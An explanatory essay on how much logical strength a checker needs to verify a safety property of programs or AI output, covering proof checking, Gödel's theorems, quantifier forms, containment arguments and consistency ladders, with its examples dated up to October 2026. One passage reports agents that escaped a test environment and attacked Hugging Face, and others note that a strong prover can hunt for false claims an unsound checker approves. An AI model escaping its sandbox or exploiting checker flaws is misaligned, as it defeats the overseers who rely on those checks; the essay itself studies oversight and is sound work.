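# How much reasoning power an AI needs to check a safety property

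## Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a mathematical argument detailed enough for a machine to check every step. Checking a proof usually takes much less ability than finding it, which is the main reason people who work on AI safety care about formal proofs. AI systems now produce mathematics and software that their users could not have produced and often cannot follow. If such a system has to supply, with each result, evidence that a small program can check, the people in charge need to trust only that program, and they don't need to match the system's ability. How capable the program must be depends on the claim. Logicians and computer scientists have worked out much of the answer over the past century, mostly without AI in mind.

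The *checker* is the trusted party, either a program or a person. The *prover* is the stronger, untrusted system that makes claims. A *certificate* is the finite evidence that the prover supplies, which the checker can test by a procedure that always stops. Formal proofs are the main kind of certificate.

### What a checker does

A *theory* is a fixed set of axioms together with rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A formal proof in a theory is a list of statements, ending with the theorem, in which each statement is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by one of the rules.

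Peano arithmetic (PA) is a theory of the natural numbers. It has axioms for addition and multiplication, and an induction axiom for each property that its formulas can express. By this axiom, if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) is a much stronger theory, about finite and infinite sets. It is the default foundation of mathematics, although most mathematicians could not state its axioms precisely, as Chow (2018) remarks in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*.

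A very small proof shows what checking involves. Write S for "the next number after", so that 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. Two of the basic facts about addition are x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 then has three lines:

1. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), from the fact about x + Sy, with S0 for x and 0 for y.
2. S0 + 0 = S0, from the fact about x + 0, with S0 for x.
3. S0 + S0 = SS0, from line 1, replacing S0 + 0 by S0 as line 2 allows.

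To check line 1, a program makes the two substitutions and compares the result with the line, symbol by symbol. Checking requires no insight and ends when the list ends. Kang and Kim (2026) note in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that one can compute a limit on the number of steps in advance, given the proof and the statement. The process is the same whether the list is a language model's guess or a mathematician's work.

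Finding a proof is harder than checking one. A mechanical search can go through all possible strings of symbols, shortest first, and check each one. It will eventually reach a proof if the statement has one, but otherwise it runs forever, and somebody watching a search that is still running cannot tell which case it is. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of predicate logic, whether the formula is a theorem. Zach (2024), in *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science*, places this result at the start of computability theory. No algorithm can decide provability in PA or in ZFC either, assuming, as nearly everyone does, that these theories are consistent.

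No computable formula can give a maximum length for the shortest proof of every theorem. If one did, we could search all proofs up to that length and know for certain whether a given statement has a proof, which would contradict undecidability. Finding a proof may therefore be arbitrarily hard, in the sense that for any computable function, however fast it grows, some theorems have a shortest proof longer than that function of the theorem's own length.

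A better prover is still subject to the limit. Kang and Kim consider a loop in which a statistical model proposes candidate proofs and a deductive checker tests them, up to some computable budget. When the loop outputs "yes, this has a proof", it is always right, because it has found one. But for infinitely many provable statements, it runs out of budget and outputs "no". Better training makes the model propose good candidates earlier, so the loop finds more proofs within the budget, but it still wrongly outputs "no" for infinitely many statements.

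In practice, provers can now find far more than they used to. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

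### Soundness, completeness and Gödel's theorems

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim. It is *complete* for some kind of claim if every true claim of that kind has a certificate that the checker accepts. Either property is trivial to get alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

An overseer needs a sound checker. If a checker is incomplete, some safe programs will not be approved, and their owners must do without them or rewrite them so they are easier to certify. That can be expensive, but it doesn't let dangerous programs through. An unsound checker is worse than it may look, because a strong prover can search for false claims that the checker will approve. Soundness can fail because the axioms are false, or because the code applies the rules incorrectly, as has happened in real proof checkers. In the extreme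 case, the axioms contradict one another. Every statement then follows by the ordinary rules of logic, so the checker could accept a safety proof for any program.

However, an overseer has to give up some completeness, whatever its resources, because of two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Both apply to any consistent theory that includes elementary arithmetic and has proofs that a machine can check.

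The first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, implies that there is some sentence about the natural numbers that such a theory can neither prove nor disprove. Either the sentence or its negation is true, so some truth of arithmetic has no certificate in that theory. Adding the missing truth as an axiom produces a new theory, to which the theorem applies again. Claims of direct interest to an overseer can also lack certificates. Turing's result, as Kang and Kim present it, implies that no sound method of certification covers every program that runs forever.

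The *consistency statement* Con(T) of a theory T is the sentence of arithmetic that expresses "no proof in T ends in a contradiction". By the second incompleteness theorem, T does not prove Con(T). For instance, PA cannot prove Con(PA), but ZFC easily can. The proof in ZFC constructs the set of natural numbers and shows that the axioms of PA are all true of it, so they cannot contradict one another.

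Chow points out that a theory can prove another theory consistent without being stronger than it, though people often take the second theorem to rule this out. The theorem rules out a proof of Con(PA) in PA or in any part of PA. Gerhard Gentzen found a proof in the 1930s from assumptions that are neither weaker nor stronger than PA overall. Chow adds that a theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor reassurance, because anyone who doubted the theory would also doubt the proof.

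### A program whose safety is the Riemann hypothesis

Consider a program that runs through n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At each n it adds up the divisors of n, a sum that mathematicians write σ(n), and compares the total with

Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) ln(Hₙ), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n.

The program performs some forbidden act, such as deleting its owner's files, at the first n for which σ(n) is larger. Until then it only calculates.

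For n = 12, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) explains a quicker way to find this sum when the prime factors are known. Since 12 = 4 × 3 and the two factors share no prime, σ(12) = σ(4) × σ(3) = 7 × 4 = 28. On the other side of the comparison, H₁₂ is about 3.1032, its exponential about 22.27 and its logarithm about 1.1324, so the total is about 3.10 + 25.22 = 28.32. The program passes n = 12 by a margin of about 0.32. At n = 11, a prime, the comparison is 12 against about 25.66. Only numbers with unusually many divisors come close to the limit.

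Whether the program ever misbehaves was, until recently, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, stated by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, says that the nonreal zeros of the zeta function all have real part 1/2. This is equivalent to a tight limit on how far the count of primes can deviate from a smooth curve. *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lagarias, 2001) proves that the hypothesis is true exactly when σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) ln(Hₙ) for every n.

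His proof compares both sides with a third quantity, e^γ n ln ln n, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. If the hypothesis is true, an earlier theorem of Guy Robin keeps σ(n) below this quantity for every n from 5041 upwards, and the program's threshold lies above it. A computer check covers the numbers up to 5040. If the hypothesis is false, Robin's work shows that σ(n) exceeds the quantity infinitely often, by a margin that eventually outgrows the small distance between the quantity and the threshold. In that case the program would sooner or later act. (At n = 1 both sides equal 1. For later n the program computes digits until the two sides separate, and a careful version works on many n at once, so that a tie could not hold up the rest.)

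An overseer would have learned very little from watching the program run. Lagarias points out that any counterexample would have to be very large, and that the exceptions would be very sparse even if the hypothesis were false. The claim that the program is safe is about every number, which logicians call a Π1 statement, so successful tests cannot prove it, however many there are.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant (software for writing and checking formal proofs). The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

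They used four tests that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, had set out nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The formal statement must mean what people think it means, the code must compile, the code must prove that exact statement, and the proof must be valid. People have to judge the first. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement, and several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the raw proof.

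Sutherland (2026), a mathematician at MIT who logged the runs, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The versions of the checkers con-leche and con-ron bundled with a recent release of Lean could not check the file because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A newer build of con-leche accepted the file. No checker added a new axiom, and Lean's own *kernel*, the small component that ultimately accepts or rejects every proof, accepted all 175,187 modules.

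There is also a proof that the checker con-leche cannot accept a false proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Breitner built it after AI models had become good at finding bugs in existing checkers. The guarantee holds relative to set theory, so we still have to trust the axioms of set theory, as one would expect from Gödel's second theorem.

The file certifies the hypothesis, not the divisor-sum program. A full certificate for the program would also need formal versions of Robin's and Lagarias's arguments that the hypothesis implies the inequality, and a proof that the code carries out the comparison correctly. That is modest work compared with the 17 million lines. The program has not changed since October 2026 and is just as safe as it was then, but an overseer can now have grounds for calling it safe because a prover found the certificate.

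### Three measures of strength

A checker's strength can be measured by the axioms it accepts, the length of the proofs it can read, or its computing power, so there is no single answer to how strong it must be.

More computing speed does not make up for a missing axiom. A PA proof checker on a supercomputer could read proofs of astronomical length and still never verify Con(PA), because PA is consistent and so, by Gödel's second theorem, cannot prove it. A ZFC checker on an old laptop can verify Con(PA) from a short proof that uses the set of natural numbers as a model of PA.

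Strong axioms don't remove the need for adequate hardware either. Lean's axioms are strong; Hales cites a 1997 result of Benjamin Werner that the type theory behind Lean can encode all of ZFC, while translating that type theory back into set theory requires extra axioms for very large infinite sets. Yet when Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He succeeded with the same axioms on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

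A proof can be made much shorter without changing its axioms. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the statements are identical, that the proof uses the same three axioms, and that six checking kernels accepted it. The original took 21 hours to compile on a high-end cloud machine, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, and the short version takes one to two hours on an ordinary computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory. An overseer with modest equipment might do better to demand a shorter proof than to buy a bigger machine, if a shorter proof exists and the prover can find it.

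Longer proofs often take more computing power to check, but a short line in a proof can also require a long calculation. In Sutherland's log, five modules of the Riemann proof contained lines like this, which leave the calculation to the checker. The checker lean4lean reached its default step limit on all five modules, and accepted them when Sutherland reran it with a higher limit.

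## The logical form of safety properties

The divisor-sum program is safe if every number passes a certain test. The claim that a program answers every request, or that it never leaks a secret, has a different form. A claim's form determines what kind of evidence can settle it and whether the checker needs strong axioms.

### Σ1, Π1 and Π2

All three forms start from a mechanical test R, which a program can run on any numbers and which always ends.

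- A Σ1 statement has the form ∃w R(w): some number w passes the test.
- A Π1 statement has the form ∀w R(w): every number w passes.
- A Π2 statement has the form ∀n ∃t R(n, t): for every n there is a t such that the pair passes.

To prove a Σ1 statement, a prover only has to supply one number that passes the test. The checker then runs the test, which requires no axioms beyond those of ordinary calculation. One failing number refutes a Π1 statement, but no finite list of passes proves it. A Π2 statement is harder both to prove and to refute. Finding a t that passes for a given n settles the statement only for that n. Refuting it requires showing that, for some n, every t fails, which is a Π1 claim.

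Kang and Kim explain that Σ comes from an older way of writing "some" as a sum, that Π comes from writing "every" as a product, and that the subscript counts the blocks of "some" and "every". Two "every"s in a row make one block, because a single number can encode a pair.

Claims about programs take these forms once we number the steps. We can check whether a program halts within t steps by running it for t steps, so "the program halts" is the Σ1 statement that, for some t, it halts within t steps.

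Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs from an AI assistant and decides which ones may run. He writes three rules as formulas about a program p:

- **Safety:** ∀t ¬B(p, t), where B(p, t) means that p performs the forbidden act within t steps. This is Π1.
- **Response:** ∀n ∃t A(p, n, t), where A(p, n, t) means that p answers input n within t steps. This is Π2.
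- **Confidentiality:** Out(p, 0) = Out(p, 1), where Out(p, h) is everything that p publishes when the secret is h. This is also Π2.

The confidentiality formula has no visible quantifiers, but the two outputs it compares may be endless. They are equal if every value in one run's output eventually appears at the same position in the other's.

The last two rules cannot be rewritten as Π1 formulas. For response, any question of the form "is there, for every n, an m that passes?" can be turned into a program that, on input n, tries m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and answers at the first success. The program answers every input exactly when the answer to the question is yes. A Π1 formula for response would therefore turn every Π2 question into a Π1 question, which logicians have long known is impossible.

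Changing the rule is easier. If the program must answer within a time limit computable from the input, response becomes Π1, because checking whether it answered in time is a mechanical test on n alone. Pérez-Acle's observer sees which values come out and in what order, but not when. If the observer also had a clock, any difference between the runs would show at some particular step, and confidentiality would become Π1 too. This version is stricter, because a program would fail it just for running slower with one secret than with the other.

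### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists use "safety" in a narrower sense than most people do. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its runs are in the set.

A property is a *safety* property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. It is a *liveness* property if every finite beginning can be continued into a run that satisfies it. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens.

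The bad thing that a safety property rules out need not be dangerous. Serving customers in the order they arrive is a safety property, because nobody can undo serving the wrong customer first. "After a fire starts, the alarm eventually sounds" is a liveness property, although lives depend on it. Requiring an AI system to stop eventually after its operators tell it to is a liveness property, but requiring it to stop within five seconds is a safety property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, a correct sorting program must never stop with a wrongly sorted list, which is a safety property, and must eventually stop, which is a liveness property.

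The distinction matches the logical forms only roughly. The claim that a program has a safety property is Π1 if a machine can recognise the bad beginnings of runs. Confidentiality doesn't fit the scheme, because each of these properties holds or fails for a single run, and a leak is a difference between two runs.

Safety and liveness properties are also proved differently. To prove safety, one usually finds an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, stays true after every step, and rules out the bad thing. Suppose a program starts with x = 0, adds 2 to x forever, and deletes a file if x ever equals 7. The invariant "x is even" takes a few lines to verify and covers infinitely many steps. To prove liveness, one finds a quantity that falls with each step and cannot fall forever. A program that counts down from a whole number n and answers at 0 must eventually answer, because there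 are only finitely many whole numbers between 0 and n.

A proof of a Π1 claim also requires less trust in the axioms. As Kang and Kim explain, if a theory with basic arithmetic proves a false Π1 statement, there is a counterexample, and a calculation within the theory confirms it. The theory then proves both the statement and its negation, so it is inconsistent. Any Π1 statement that a consistent theory of this kind proves is therefore true, even if some of the theory's other theorems are false.

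A consistent theory can still prove false Π2 claims. For example, if we add to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the enlarged theory is still consistent by Gödel's second theorem. Suppose a program, on any input, searches for a contradiction in PA and answers when it finds one. The enlarged theory proves that the program answers on every input, but the program never answers because PA has no contradiction.

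### What certificates can cover

The limits on certificates come from the *halting problem*, the problem of telling whether a given program ever stops. If a program D could always tell, we could use it to write a program G that, on input n, runs forever if program number n stops on input n, and stops otherwise. G would then stop on its own number exactly when it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so D cannot exist.

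A halting program has a simple certificate, the number of steps it takes. No sound system of certificates covers every program that runs forever. If one did, we could solve the halting problem by searching for both kinds of certificate at once, since we would always find one.

This limit also applies to safety. For any machine M, we can write a program that simulates M internally and performs the forbidden act if M halts. This program is safe exactly when M runs forever, so a system of certificates for all safe programs would yield certificates for all machines that run forever. Logicians call such a translation a *reduction*. Pérez-Acle uses reductions to prove his first theorem, which appears in the table.

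| Rule | Form | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never performs the forbidden act | Π1 | Yes | No |
| Always answers eventually | Π2 | No | No |
| Output does not depend on the secret | Π2 | No | No |

If the program performs the forbidden act, the certificate of the violation is the number of steps it takes to do so, and the checker checks this by running the program for that many steps.

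The argument for the response rule uses two programs built from a machine M. The first ignores its input, simulates M, and answers if M halts, so it breaks the rule exactly when M runs forever. The second, on input n, simulates M for n steps, then loops if M has halted and answers otherwise, so it obeys the rule exactly when M runs forever. A method for certifying either all violations or all compliant programs would therefore also certify every machine that runs forever.

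Confidentiality works the same way. A program that publishes the secret once M halts is compliant exactly when M runs forever. A program that publishes 0 immediately if the secret is 0, but waits for M to halt before publishing 0 if the secret is 1, leaks the secret exactly when M runs forever.

A sound checker can still certify infinitely many programs. But for each sound checker of safe programs, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that it cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and performs the forbidden act if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would perform the act and the checker would be unsound. So no such certificate exists, and the program searches forever without performing the act. The program is longer than the checker by only a fixed amount.

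Such programs seem to arise rarely by chance. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but a 128-step test missed none at any program length. For confidentiality, tests of every length wrongly rejected a few compliant programs, up to 0.37%. Every program wrongly rejected at 1,024 or 4,096 steps published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so stopping after any finite number of steps made the outputs look unequal. These rates give no assurance against a strong prover, which would not choose its programs at random.

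Pérez-Acle's second theorem considers rules that judge programs only by visible behaviour, such as what they publish, and identifies all those that certificates can cover. Every program on one side of such a rule has a certificate exactly when a machine can list finite records of events such that a program is on that side if and only if its behaviour begins with one of them.

The property must meet two conditions. A program that has it must keep it whatever else the program does, and some finite part of the program's behaviour must be enough to establish it. "Has performed the forbidden act" meets both conditions. "Never performs it" fails the first, since the program may act later, and "answers every input" fails the second. Leaking also fails the first, because a program that has published a value in only one of the two runs may later publish it in the other and so no longer count as leaking.

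A program that never does anything visible either keeps or breaks a given rule about visible behaviour. Every other program does at least as much, so if the side containing this silent program had complete certificates, the first condition would put every program on that side. Therefore, if some programs keep the rule and others break it, at least one side lacks complete certificates.

*Rice's theorem* (1953) is an older and coarser result of the same kind. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others do not, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

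Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to require a visible act where they can, such as having the program publish a signed attestation before it acts. Certificates can cover compliance with such a rule. But a program can publish its attestation and then delete the files, so the rule helps only if the attestation is good evidence of what the program will do.

### Better guessers

Kang and Kim show that a loop of model and checker wrongly gives up on infinitely many problems, a result they call proposer independence. The result holds for any mechanical test, not only for proofs, as long as no algorithm decides which problems have a solution. Under that condition, training the model on every known exploit would not prevent these failures.

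To prove this, suppose the loop were wrong on only finitely many problems. We could list those problems in a table with their correct answers, and use the table instead of the loop whenever one of them came up. The corrected loop would then decide every problem, which is impossible. The proof requires only that a computer can run the model, so it applies equally to a highly capable model and to one that lists candidates in alphabetical order.

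In security testing, the candidates are attacks, and "no" means "no violation found". An attacker wants to prove the Σ1 statement that some attack works, and a better model helps by finding that attack sooner. A defender wants to prove the Π1 statement that no attack works, which a failed search does not establish. Kang and Kim's example is the breach of July 2026, when agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents chained vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

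A better guesser can still help the defender by searching for a proof of safety instead of an attack. The claim that such a proof exists is Σ1, and the proof establishes the Π1 claim the defender wants. The remaining risk is that the checker, the axioms, the formal definition of a violation or the model of the deployed system is wrong.

### From undecidability to "AI safety cannot be verified"

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine. Their argument has four premises:

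1. The machine is a program R that acts on the world according to an input D, the state of the world.
2. To contain it, we need a procedure that blocks R exactly when running it on D would harm humans. The procedure must therefore decide whether harm would follow.
3. No algorithm can decide this for every R and D. Otherwise we could take any program, add a harmful act at the end, and find out whether the program halts by asking whether the combination does harm.
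4. A superintelligent R can simulate any program, its input can describe any program, and its language includes an operation that harms humans.

They conclude that no algorithm solves the containment problem.

The third premise is a theorem, and nobody in this debate disputes it. The second is stronger than necessary. A procedure that blocks R *exactly* when it would do harm is both sound (it blocks every harmful program) and complete (it allows every harmless one), and an overseer can do without completeness. Alfonseca and colleagues say that, at best, we must accept a small positive error rate. They don't consider that the overseer could err only by blocking harmless programs.

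The fourth premise doesn't extend a result about every program to this particular machine either, because a machine can simulate any program without its harmful acts depending on the result. For example, an interpreter with no instruction for deleting files can run any program but will never delete a file. The halting problem makes a machine's safety hard to determine only if a harmful act by the machine depends on whether an arbitrary computation halts.

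The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) also notes that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. It adds that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Even some pessimists accept that the impossibility results are limited in scope. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), which argues that powerful AI is uncontainable, remarks that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses undecidability to argue against general guarantees of alignment, but grants that such worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

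### Systems built to be provable

An overseer does not have to accept arbitrary programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose starting from a finite set of components with proven properties and combining them only by operations that preserve those properties. This yields infinitely many systems, each guaranteed by construction to have the properties. They also require every system to halt.

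An ordinary neural network meets this requirement because it performs a fixed amount of calculation for each input. If the input has L bits, one could in principle check all 2^L inputs, but this would take too long for realistic L. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest adding a filter. A "judge" program inspects each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a default output that the judge is known to accept. The overseer then needs to verify only the filter, however opaque the network is. As Melo and colleagues acknowledge, it is still difficult to write a judge that captures what people want.

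Despite the paper's title, halting alone does not resolve the undecidability. Consider a program that takes an even number greater than 2 and outputs "fine" if it is the sum of two primes, and a forbidden word otherwise. The program always halts because there are only finitely many pairs of primes to try. But it avoids the forbidden word on every input if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which Pérez-Acle treats as still open. The network's case is decidable because the network halts and its input has a fixed length. The filter works for inputs of any length because it tests each output as it comes and doesn't have to prove anything about the others.

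An AI agent runs a model in a loop, and the loop may never halt even if each call to the model does. The judge may then never receive a final output to inspect. Melo and colleagues propose restoring the guarantee of halting with a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) grants that a single fixed, finite system is decidable by exhaustive search, but objects that an AI able to rewrite itself may become any other finite system. He cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences true in every finite structure. He adds that using one AI to supervise another only raises the same problem for the supervisor. This argument again concerns all systems at once, but an overseer needs a guarantee only for the versions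 the AI can actually become, and can refuse any change that lacks a certificate.

Gumbau Mezquita's theorem does not support his further conclusion that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. A counterexample is a program that answers 1 to every input, under a modification rule that adds 1 to all of a program's answers. The program computes something new after each modification, yet a two-line induction proves that it will still answer every input after any number of modifications. The example still works if the rule also makes every program that answers 0 to input 0 loop forever, and this addition is enough to satisfy the conditions of his theorem.

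His argument about delay is stronger. Checking takes time, so a system that modifies itself will run for a while without a certificate unless its overseer makes it wait for the checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues rejected restricted systems in advance, arguing that problems such as epidemics and climate change need machines written in fully general languages, with the state of the world as their input. But particular programs written in a general language can still have properties that are provable, and Kang and Kim cite verified operating-system kernels and compilers as examples. It is harder to say whether a system designed to allow such proofs could be capable enough to deal with an epidemic, and undecidability does not settle the question.

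## Axioms needed to prove that a program never fails

No checker can certify every safe program, but when one theory cannot prove a program safe, a slightly stronger theory may have a short proof. So we can ask which axioms are enough to prove a given program safe.

### A program that searches for a contradiction

Let T be any sound theory that includes PA. A program C goes through all strings of symbols, shortest first, and checks whether each one is a proof in T that 0 = 1. If it finds such a proof, it deletes its owner's files. C is safe because T is consistent. But "C is safe" is another way of writing Con(T), so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T does not prove it.

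This argument assumes only that T is consistent, so T might still "prove" that C is unsafe. For example, the consistent theory from the previous section, PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, proves that its own axioms lead to a contradiction. It therefore proves that the program searching for a contradiction will delete the files, although the program never does. A sound theory cannot make this mistake, so it proves neither that C is safe nor that C is unsafe. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras* (2018) notes in an appendix that one standard argument for full independence assumes ω-consistency, which is stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness.

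If we add Con(T) to T as an axiom, the new theory proves that C is safe in a few lines. C acts only if it finds a proof of 0 = 1 in T, and the axiom rules that out. Adding the axiom requires little extra trust from an overseer, because anyone who relies on proofs in T to decide which programs to run already relies on T's consistency.

Artemov (2026) argues in *Provability of Consistency* that PA can prove its own consistency, contrary to the usual reading of Gödel's theorem. For each number n, PA proves that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in PA. PA also proves that a certain computable procedure finds a PA proof of this fact for every n. In his view, this amounts to proving consistency, and the single sentence Con(PA) is a stronger claim because in some models of the axioms it also covers infinite "nonstandard" numbers.

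A simple procedure gives the same formal result. It checks whether a given n encodes a contradiction. If n doesn't, the calculation is the proof we want. If n does, the procedure derives the desired statement from the contradiction, from which everything follows. This would work even if PA were inconsistent, so it gives no reassurance. Artemov answers that the reassurance comes from the informal argument, and that formalising it only shows which assumptions it uses. Either way, an overseer using PA can prove that the program searching PA for a contradiction will not act within any given number of steps, but not that the program never acts.

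### The consistency ladder

T + Con(T) has the same blind spot one level up. It cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot certify the program that searches T + Con(T) for a contradiction. We can add that consistency statement too, and continue:

- T₀ = T
- Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + Con(Tₙ)

Each theory on this ladder is strictly stronger than the one below it if T is sufficiently strong and proves no false Σ1 statements (*Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic*, 2016).

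The ladder continues past the finite rungs. Its later rungs are numbered by ordinals, which extend counting into the infinite. The ordinal ω comes after all the finite numbers, followed by ω + 1, and so on. The theory T_ω has all the axioms of all the finite rungs. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so every theorem of T_ω is already a theorem of some Tₙ. But T_ω does not prove Con(T_ω), and adding it as an axiom gives T_ω₊₁.

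No fixed level of consistency strength is enough to prove every safe program safe. In *The pattern of consistency strength for membership in a computably enumerable set*, Hamkins and Stonestrom (2026) consider a program that lists numbers forever, for which no algorithm can decide which numbers will appear. They recall an earlier result of Hamkins that the true statements of the form "n never appears" have no upper limit in consistency strength. Even the large cardinal axioms, the strongest that set theorists study, leave infinitely many of these statements unproved.

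### Turing's completeness theorem

Alan Turing proved in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938) that every true Π1 statement can be proved at rung ω + 1 of some ladder. The modern version of the result uses ladders that start from PA, while Turing used a different base theory. Every safe program would then have a certificate just past the first infinite rung, which seems to contradict the limits on certificates.

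There are many ladders of theories, because writing Con(T_ω) as a sentence of arithmetic requires a program that lists the axioms of T_ω, and two programs that list the same axioms can yield sentences of very different strength. The listing program works from a *notation* for ω, which is itself a program that outputs a notation for each finite rung in turn.

Let p be a safe program. Turing's trick is to encode in the notation the statement that p is safe. On input n, the notation first runs p for n steps.

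1. If p has not misbehaved, it outputs the ordinary notation for n.
2. If p has misbehaved, it outputs a special notation b that is its own successor.

The theory at rung b would have its own consistency as an axiom, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. The base theory can prove this. At rung ω + 1, the new axiom is that the theory at rung ω is consistent, so b never appears and p never misbehaves.

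If p is safe, b never appears and the notation is a genuine notation for ω. If p is unsafe, the same construction gives a notation that denotes no ordinal, and the resulting theory is inconsistent, so it proves the false statement that p is safe. A checker that accepted notations without verifying them would therefore be unsound. But to verify this notation, the checker would have to determine whether p is safe, which is the question it was trying to answer.

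Turing saw this and wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value". Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, adds that the consistency statements at the lower levels are not needed in the proof. In 1962 Solomon Feferman extended the result from Π1 statements to all truths of arithmetic. He replaced the consistency statements with stronger axioms, roughly "whatever this theory proves is true". According to *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024), his proof also relies on non-standard descriptions of the axioms.

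An overseer can avoid the problem by choosing one well-understood system of notations in advance, as Turing suggested. The resulting sequence of theories no longer proves every true Π1 statement, but each step in it has a definite meaning. Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2024), in *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings*, report that logicians recognise natural notations when they see them but still lack a general definition. They tried to define them using orderings that simple automata can recognise, but concluded that this approach did not meet their goals.

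### How small an uncertifiable program can be

The program C is long because it contains a complete proof checker for T. Researchers have investigated how short a safe program can be when a strong theory like ZFC cannot prove it safe. They use Turing machines, which read and write 0s and 1s on an endless tape. A table gives the machine's next move for each symbol and each of its n internal states, so n measures the program's length. If we treat halting as the forbidden act, a machine is safe when it runs forever.

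Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first explicit machine whose safety ZFC cannot prove. Aaronson announced it with 7,918 states in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, and the paper, *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), gives 7,910. They judged that a machine that searched directly through the proofs of ZFC would need far more states. Their machine instead looks for a counterexample to a statement about graphs that Harvey Friedman had connected to the consistency of a theory stronger than ZFC. Friedman has not published a proof of that connection, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. The same page lists the later records for the fewest states. Those records are for ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, but the two theories can prove exactly the same machines safe.

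| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

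The last three records come with computer-checked proofs, which people wrote with Claude's help. The record machines search directly through the proofs of ZF.

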